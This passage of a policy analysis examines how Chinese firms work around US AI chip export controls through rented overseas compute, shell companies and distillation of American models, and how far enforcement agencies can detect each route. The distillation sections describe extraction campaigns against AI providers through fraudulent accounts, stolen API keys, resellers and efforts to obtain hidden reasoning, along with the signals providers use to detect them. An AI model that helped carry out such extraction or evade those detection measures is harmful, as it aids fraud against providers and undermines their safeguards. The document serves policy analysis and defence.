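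Running a finished model is easier to split up than training one. A chip in Johor can answer one user's question without relying on a chip in Bangkok, so a company could spread a chatbot's computing over many small contracts. The rule makes this inconvenient but not necessarily unlawful. The same goes for small, separate experiments.

It is also unclear how the rule would work when the customer links the sites itself and the operators are unconnected. Each operator would see 750 chips and encrypted data flowing elsewhere. Only someone with both operators' records could add up the chips, and BIS has no general right to see the customer records of foreign data centres.

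### Hiding the parent

An operator sees how many chips its tenants rent, when they use them, who pays and which internet addresses they log in from. It usually doesn't look at what they compute, and many customers wouldn't accept an operator that did. This gap matters less to BIS because the threshold depends on who the tenant is and how many chips it gets, and the operator can count chips without access to the model.

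Identifying the tenant can be harder. The Wall Street Journal reported that the engineers with the suitcases worked for a company that had rented servers through a Malaysian firm with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A check of the Malaysian register would have shown local names. A Chinese company could also rent from a middleman, such as a small Singaporean cloud company that has rented the chips from the operator. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so using a middleman doesn't make the rental lawful, but the operator has to find out about the Chinese company.

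Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects that all data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership. Even before the rule, Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud companies that they would need to verify customers and document each transaction. Latham & Watkins also suggests checking where users log in from and keeping audit logs. The logs could help investigators later, but login locations are weaker evidence. A cheap service can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, and a real Singapore login could come from one of Alibaba's employees there.

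Size is probably the best clue. Very few companies in South-East Asia could use 36,000 B200s or pay for them, so an unknown Malaysian start-up that ordered that many would attract attention from its landlord, its bank and Nvidia. A tenant with 2,000 H100s is also far above the limit, but is much easier to pass off as a local business.

The exemption for recommendation systems raises a different problem because it depends on what the chips compute. Garekar mentions TikTok's local operations as a possible beneficiary. Chips that recommend videos to Malaysian users in the evening could train a language model overnight. An operator would notice only by inspecting the tenant's work or at least studying its patterns of use closely. BIS presumably accepted this risk to avoid cutting off ordinary online businesses.

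### Operators that already have their chips

BIS has less power over chips already running in Johor than over chips still in an American warehouse, for which it can refuse a licence. If an operator installed the chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese tenant ever since, there may be no new export or change of use to license. The wording of the 90-day deadline seems to reflect this. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which would mainly affect their next order of chips.

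That threat should work well on a company that wants to grow. In March 2026, Aolani had $100 million worth of hardware and plans for $2.5 billion more, so without access to Nvidia it would have lost nearly all of its expected business. An operator with a full data center and a long contract has less to lose. It might keep serving its Chinese tenant until the chips are obsolete, which takes only a few years. BIS could respond by putting the operator on the Entity List, which would also make spare parts and other American goods harder to get.

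BIS can also put pressure on the host country. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations among the possible penalties. This threat gives Malaysia a reason to check on operators that BIS can't search. But import restrictions would also hurt Malaysian companies that have never rented out chips.

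Governments haven't always cooperated well, even when both sides wanted to investigate. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its inquiry into server purchases despite its repeated requests, Garekar reports.

### Were some earlier rentals already unlawful?

BIS also says in the new rule that some data-centre deployments involving Chinese tenants were already unlawful before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but "contestable". A lot of money is at stake, because companies could be prosecuted if they broke the old rules, but not if they merely used a gap in them.

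The operators have a strong case that renting did not previously require a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, relies on the 2009 and 2014 opinions to conclude that US controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to countries that couldn't receive the hardware. Garekar likewise writes that serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was not illegal until BIS acted. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to apply for a licence, which would be hard to explain if they had already needed one.

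However, the opinions dealt only with whether a cloud provider exports the data or software that its customers use. They didn't allow suppliers to ship chips to a data centre regardless of what they knew about the tenant's plans. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that BIS based its May 2025 warning on existing "catch-all" controls, which cover dangerous uses of otherwise permitted goods. A supplier could therefore have broken the old rules if it knew a model was for Chinese military intelligence, or if it sold chips to a company it knew was secretly controlled from China.

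BIS's view is persuasive for cases like those, but not for ordinary commercial training. Without evidence of military use or hidden ownership, Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's chips looks like avoidance.

The rule's legal basis may also be challenged. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed by 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access itself. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, argued that under current law BIS had "no authority to require a license" for it. An operator that sued over the new rule could cite his statement against the government. BIS could answer that the rule licenses the movement and use of chips, over which it has long had authority, and not remote logins.

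A control on exported chips doesn't cover a chip that stays in California, so the last case in the table appears to need no licence. The bill would cover that case, because its definition of remote access applies to any item under US jurisdiction that a foreign person uses over a network from a different location.

### Supporters, landlords and host countries

Supporters see renting chips as equivalent to exporting them. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, argues that American chips in data centres outside China are fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. BIS (2026) gives the same reason for the rule, which it says brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

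One argument for allowing rentals is that the US government keeps more control over a Chinese company that rents chips than over one that buys them on the black market, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer in an afternoon but nobody can remotely switch off a smuggled chip. The rent also pays for data centres outside China. But cutting off a customer doesn't recover a model it has already downloaded, and until November the government had no clear legal power to order a cutoff. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* gives a different reason for opposing controls on remote access, which is that they would probably limit innovation in the United States too.

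Data-centre operators in the five countries have the most to lose. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where local operators need licences and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Even a Singaporean company with no Chinese customers will have to wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need. The exemption is partly justified because BIS can inspect and punish American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

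Singapore has avoided criticising the rule openly. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws. The government is also negotiating, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). China's commerce ministry, by contrast, has threatened countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

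The rule was prepared during the Megaspeed scandal, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. BIS also skipped the usual consultation before issuing it. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. If BIS raised the threshold tenfold, an operator could rent about 7,580 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

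## Does model distillation get round chip controls?

A Chinese company can also benefit from advanced chips without buying or renting any. It can ask an American AI model that runs on them questions and use the answers to train its own model. Training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation. US rules restrict the sale of chips and, since November 2026, much of the remote access to them, but they don't cover the text a model produces.

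### From answers to a trained model

American AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get back an answer. The customer never receives the model itself. To distil it, a company prepares a large number of prompts, saves the answers, throws out the poor ones and trains a student on the rest. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

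$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. $L$ falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

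A student model learns more from an answer that includes the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its conclusion. American companies often hide this reasoning or show customers only a summary, and much of the conflict over distillation is about attempts to get it anyway.

### Which costs it saves

Without a teacher model, a developer has to pay experts to write good solutions or use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The failed attempts also use chip time. With distillation, the provider's chips produce each solution once, and the student's developer can reuse it as often as it likes.

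But a student can learn from a solution to a geometry problem only if it already knows a good deal of language and mathematics, which it learns by pre-training on text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train its V3 model. Suppose a company trained a student of the same size on 151 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens, or 302 billion tokens. Computing needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so this would take about 54,000 chip-hours, 2% of what V3's pre-training took. It would take three days on the 757 H100s that an operator may rent to Chinese companies without a licence, compared with five months for V3's pre-training.

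The student model also needs chips whenever somebody uses it. Distillation can reduce the number of chips needed if a small student does a job that would otherwise require a large model, but a company with millions of users still needs a lot of them.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. This is persuasive for training the student model, but less so for collecting the answers it learns from, because Anthropic's computers do most of that work.

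### How much capability passes over

In January 2025, DeepSeek published one of the clearest measurements with its R1 reasoning model. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. It also trained one of the same base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The scores below are percentages on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

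| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion student, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32-billion model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7-billion student, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion student, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student in the table reached about 90% of its teacher's scores with a twentieth of the parameters, and did much better than the same model without a teacher. The smallest student reached barely a quarter of the teacher's programming score, so good answers from a teacher don't make up for a weak student model.

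Even a few examples can help. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions and Google Gemini's reasoning for each. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on the same mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned from the examples how to use it.

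Distilled models do worse on tasks their training examples don't cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but improved little on such tasks. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current best models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

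These experiments are a limited guide to the campaigns of 2026. DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's full reasoning, but American companies normally don't show customers all of a model's reasoning. The tests also used short problems with easily checked answers, while distillers now mostly want a model's ability to write software or carry out long tasks using other programs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that distillation gave "significant uplift" in such areas in the company's own research, but Anthropic published no figures.

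### Six companies and hundreds of millions of exchanges

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

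They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and didn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in August and September. These teachers could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1, which caused the stir.

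The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). An exchange is one prompt and its answer. The numbers that Anthropic published in September were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
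|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Only some of the exchanges became training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

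Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Still, the three agencies probably didn't just repeat its findings, because they also describe the distillation of OpenAI, Google and xAI models and name StepFun, which doesn't appear in Anthropic's September figures. Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations in February.

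### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

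Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. The review shows that the practice is common, but does not show that it explains most of China's AI progress. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were training systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Military use matters to the US government even if the amounts of data are small.

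Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of American companies' safeguards against distillation, according to one person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough for the safeguards to help delay a flagship model. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that same week and credited its performance to a new design, which supports the view that engineering matters too.

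Moonshot's expected delays, reported in the same article, are a sign that distillation can't replace chips. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Even with the many millions of answers that Anthropic says it collected from Claude, Moonshot still needed foreign data centres to train its models on schedule.

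### Is it evasion?

No chip export control forbids distillation, so using it to get around the controls is avoidance, like resource shuffling under CBAM. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and a company that breaks these terms can lose its accounts and face a lawsuit. Under its own policy, Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

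The way a company gets access can be a crime, though. Anthropic describes accounts opened with false identities and stolen credit cards, and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Using a stolen card is fraud whatever the buyer does with the model's answers.

It is less clear whether distillation can also be theft of trade secrets. American law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An American AI company could make a similar argument about millions of answers copied from its model, especially if the distiller had used deceptive prompts to extract hidden reasoning.

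US Commerce Department officials raised the possibility of intellectual-property theft with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard AI technique. It was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard. Anthropic itself says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, goes further and calls Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). People have always learned from rivals' products, and American companies trained their own models on books and websites, mostly without the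 authors' permission.

One could accept learning from a model's answers and still object to using fake accounts and stolen keys to get them. A federal judge drew a similar distinction in 2025, finding that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The comparison isn't exact, because authors don't make their readers agree not to write a competing book.

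Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies erode the lead that the controls are meant to protect. It does so whether or not the companies obtained the answers they train on honestly. But the controls still raise the cost of pre-training and running a model, so distillation weakens them without making them useless.

### What a provider can notice

A single distillation prompt usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might request. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

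The accounts can also look odd because some share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. The three agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and for subscriptions used far more than one person plausibly could. Anthropic noticed that, in one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

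Honest customers can produce some of the same patterns. A company might, for example, sort a million customer complaints with one standard prompt. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which distillers control 10,000, and its software flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.5% of the others. It would flag 9,000 distillers' accounts and about 50,000 honest ones. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. If the provider did this to every flagged account, more than five honest accounts would get altered answers for each distiller's account. Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation instead of judging each account separately, which should reduce such mistakes.

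### What escapes the provider's view

Chinese companies often reach American models through resellers called transfer stations, which send many customers' requests through their own accounts. The provider can see the reseller's account but not the customer behind each request. Anthropic found that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

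Students, professors and programmers in China also use these services, so the market would exist without distillation. They pay 70–90% less than the official price, according to Uren, partly because resellers exploit free trial credits and sell records of their customers' exchanges to AI companies. At an assumed official price of $25 per million tokens, the 302 billion tokens in the earlier example would cost about $7.6 million. With those discounts, a reseller would charge $0.8 million to $2.3 million.

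A company that buys such records may never send the provider a prompt. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The people who wrote the prompts wanted the answers for their own use, so their requests wouldn't show the repetitive patterns of a distillation campaign. The provider might detect the reseller, but it couldn't see what happened to the saved text.

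Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because anyone can download them and run them privately, leaving the developer no account to close and no prompts to examine. The three agencies list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, among Moonshot's teacher models, although OpenAI's licence allows almost any use. If Moonshot distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, other companies can distil that model without sending prompts to Anthropic. They still need their own or rented chips to run the teacher model, so chip controls have some effect.

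### Proposals to restrict it

Providers have already made distillation harder. Anthropic now gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the company has also introduced "preserved thinking", which limits changes to the earlier part of a conversation. But Uren reports that some resellers' agents recruit real people in poor countries to pass the identity checks.

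Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees considered those models' safeguards weaker. Moonshot has turned to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The three agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information about suspicious activity.

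The US government could restrict access to the models themselves. It briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them at the end of June 2026. Uren thinks these controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants Congress to pass House bill 8283, which is meant to deter theft of American AI models, and the government to put the companies involved on the Entity List. As of October 2026, the government had not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou. Reuters had reported in June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to go on the list, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

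Putting companies on the Entity List might deter those that depend on American suppliers or investors, but it wouldn't cut off their access to a model's answers. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic still counted more than 3.4 million exchanges from it in 17 days in the summer of 2026.

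## What can enforcement agencies see of each workaround?

Anthropic could count Zhipu's exchanges because they ran through its own computers. Enforcement agencies rarely have records that good. The best evidence is usually held by a company they don't control, so what they can see depends largely on whether the law can force that company to hand it over and how long the evidence lasts. Officials are also more likely to detect a scheme if goods must pass through customs or if someone gains by reporting it.

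These answers hold for early December 2026, before the EU has formally adopted its CBAM amendments:

| Workaround | What crosses a border? | Who holds the revealing record? | Can the agency compel it? | Who gains by reporting it? | Can a later check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource shuffling | Clean goods, truthfully declared | The EU registry for imports, the exporter for everything else | Imports yes, other sales no | EU producers | Yes, as a pattern in trade data |
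| Rerouting | The goods, through an EU port | The importer, the carrier and the mill | From the importer yes, from a foreign mill no | EU producers | Often in the papers, rarely in the goods |
| Misreported emissions | The goods, without any trace of their emissions | The plant and its verifier | The verifier's papers, if the plant has registered | Hardly anyone | Only if honest records or samples survive |
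| Smuggling | Chips, often under a false description | Smugglers, freight companies and the final user | In the US yes, elsewhere only with the host government's help | Hardly anyone | Yes, in messages, payments and serial numbers |
| Shell companies | Chips, but the disguise is on paper | Owners, banks and company registers | In the US yes, elsewhere only with the host government's help | Rival buyers, if they know | Yes, in company and bank records |
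| Rented computing power | Data | The data-centre operator | Through licence conditions or the host government | Rival operators without Chinese tenants | Only if the operator kept its logs |
| Distillation | Text | The model provider and the distiller | From an American provider, if prosecutors suspect a crime | The provider | In the provider's logs, barely in the student model |

### Lawful but visible, unlawful but hidden

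Resource shuffling is the easiest of the seven workarounds to see, because a gap between a country's average emissions and those of its exports would be obvious in the EU's registry. It is also the hardest to punish, because every declaration behind that gap could be true. Without a suspected breach, officials have little ground for asking an exporter where it sent the rest of its steel.

Smuggling, by contrast, is easy to prove once the chip is found, but hard to detect. An H200 that reached Shenzhen without a licence proves a violation, whatever "unduly" means. Customs checks are of limited help in finding it. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly left the United States for a real buyer in South-East Asia, so an American officer who opened the crates would have found what the papers described. Chinese customs officers see the servers arrive and may record them correctly, but they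 have no duty to enforce American law. With steel, the customs service that sees the goods is on the same side as the authority that collects the carbon charge.

Rerouting is partly visible to enforcement agencies. A customs officer can confirm that a product is a coil, but not that it came from Turkey rather than Indonesia. The importer has to produce its purchase papers, but a foreign mill can refuse to hand over its own. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigates customs fraud outside the EU but needs the host country's cooperation, as BIS does.

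Shell companies leave good records, but in places that BIS can't search. Singapore requires most companies to tell the authorities who controls them, but the public can't read those filings. BIS would have to ask Singapore for them, and a company that hides its Chinese parent from customers may well hide it from the authorities too. Ownership records are also thin in the United States, where the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from reporting their real owners. Investigators can find the evidence later, but only once they know which company to ask about.

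### Private companies see it first

No goods pass through customs when someone rents computing power or distils a model. The first outsider with a chance to notice is a private firm, either the data-centre operator or the model provider. Under the November rule on remote access, an operator's customer and ownership records may matter as much as the chips' destination, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

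Operators and model providers have opposite incentives to report. An operator that reports a Chinese tenant loses the rent and may invite questions about its own past. The public learned about ByteDance's plans with Aolani from the press. A model provider that reports distillation loses only customers who were copying its product, and it gains an argument for government protection. Operators' reports to agencies therefore probably understate renting, while model providers' reports may overstate the importance of distillation.

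The providers' evidence is easier to get because most of it is in the United States. If prosecutors suspect credit-card fraud, they can subpoena an American provider's logs. BIS has no rule against distillation, but Anthropic has been volunteering its findings. For a data centre in Johor, BIS can demand records as a condition of a licence or ask the Malaysian government for help. Neither works well when the operator already has its chips and the government would rather keep the investment.

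It is also hard to establish who used a chip in the past. The chip stores no useful record of this, so an investigator needs the operator's contracts, payments and logs. Distillation can leave traces in the student model. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. But the web contains so much ChatGPT output that a model could learn to do this without distillation.

### What BIS has to work with

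BIS had an enforcement budget of $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year, with 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the congressional testimony of the agency's head (Kessler, 2026). That was about half of BIS's total budget, which was $235 million according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

The expansion was a clear improvement. Enforcement had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026), and BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). Before the expansion, a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia (Heritage Foundation, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*).

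Still, $122 million is about a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China within three weeks in the Supermicro case. The money also has to cover enforcement for every other controlled export, including machine tools and electronics for Russian missiles. Kessler told Congress that his officials had more leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". For 2027 he asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad, which would slightly more than double the staff. It is hard to judge whether that would be enough. In 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013.

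The officers abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether exported goods are where they should be. An analyst first picks a shipment and notifies the buyer, its government or both. An officer then arranges the visit through the US embassy and the host government. This advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, and the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly used such time to put labels on replicas.

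Picking the right shipment is difficult. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports to Russia and Belarus, analysts search millions of shipping records largely by hand. One analyst checked the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. A senior official compared the work to finding a needle in a haystack. A large server order with a plausible buyer and correct papers might not stand out.

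In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers made 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. A check was unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, for instance because the buyer refused access or had disappeared. In one case the buyer never replied and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended putting the buyer on the Unverified List, a public list of companies that BIS couldn't check, but nobody nominated the buyer. BIS also uses an internal watch list to flag companies that apply for licences, and took more than a year to add 23 of the 94 unverified parties to it.

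A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined end-use checks in China and Hong Kong. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 shipments for a check out of almost 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. That ratio overstates the gap, because the total seems to include many ordinary goods. More worryingly, officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks that BIS approved between 2020 and 2024, and managers learned this only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

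More checks in China wouldn't have exposed Company-1, because its declared address was in South-East Asia. But the Chinese figures show how much checks depend on the host government's cooperation. The number of checks rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put companies on the Unverified List, and eventually the Entity List, if their government kept blocking checks. That threat probably explains much of the increase.

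Even a good lead takes years to investigate. BIS opened 290 cases about Russia and Belarus in the two years the first audit covered, and only seven had closed by the time of the audit. An investigation generally takes four to five years, and the government normally has five years from the violation to bring charges.

### Cases that stalled inside the department

Agencies may not act on the violations they find. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI because their own cases were stalling. The CBS report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), also says that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. The investigators blamed interference from Commerce Secretary Howard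 Lutnick and others. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

The account relies on insiders, and BIS gives a very different one. Kessler says that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Both accounts could be true, because cases take years and the 2025 penalties are therefore a poor guide to what happened to investigations that year. The largest recent fines also fell on established American companies, including $95 million for Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use. Such companies keep records and can pay fines, whereas a shell company in Singapore may do neither.

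Part of the slowdown also has more ordinary explanations. High staff turnover and a long government shutdown disrupted BIS's work in 2025 and early 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

### One registry and 27 authorities

Since January 2026, EU customs has checked whether an importer of CBAM goods is authorised, or still below the 50-tonne threshold, before releasing the goods. The Commission also receives the customs data, so officials should know who imported what, how much, and from where. BIS can see an export declaration when a server leaves the United States, but until November 2026 it usually received no report when a server was resold within Malaysia.

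The data are useful only if somebody compares them. In 2025, the Council of the European Union circulated comments on the CBAM reform that included a request for the European Commission to cross-check customs information against the registry for every importer. The Commission later proposed letting national authorities request verification of the customs data they receive. A computer can easily find an importer whose declared tonnage is too low, but it can't check declared emissions the same way because customs has no independent figure to compare them with.

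Each member state has chosen its own CBAM authority, and these authorities are less uniform than the registry. The *List of the competent authorities designated by Member States* (2026) includes Austria's office for national emissions trading and a climate service in Belgium's federal ministry for health, food safety and the environment. There seems to be no published total of the authorities' staff or budgets to compare with BIS's 299 positions.

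Capacity seems to vary between countries, however. Some began accrediting verifiers much earlier than others, according to *Whose CBAM is it anyway?* (2026). *One Mechanism, Many Gateways*, a page by the consultancy PincVision, describes how the Belgian authority reconsidered procedures it had already confirmed to companies in writing. Importers deal with the authority of the country where they are established, so a dishonest trader could set up its importing company wherever officials are busiest or least experienced. The Commission can review declarations itself, which limits this advantage, but it would have to notice the trader first.

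In September 2026 the EU also decided to create its own customs authority, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026). The Commission originally proposed that the authority analyse risks using customs data from all member states. That should help with rerouting and false customs codes, which can look harmless until data from several ports are compared, but it would do little about a falsified coal test.

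The immediate bottleneck is verification. Verifiers could get access to the registry from 1 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026), but *Whose CBAM is it anyway?* expected the first verifiers to be accredited only that autumn. France's authority has warned that there may not be enough verifiers. They have until September 2027 to cover a whole year's imports, and are likely to miss things if they rush.

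Yet a shortage of verifiers harms the EU less than a shortage of export control officers harms the United States. If nobody verifies a steel mill's emissions, the importer has to use the default value and usually pays more. If an officer can't find a shipment of servers, BIS can rate the check as unverified and make it harder for the buyer to order again, but the servers are already gone.

### Journalists, rivals and informers

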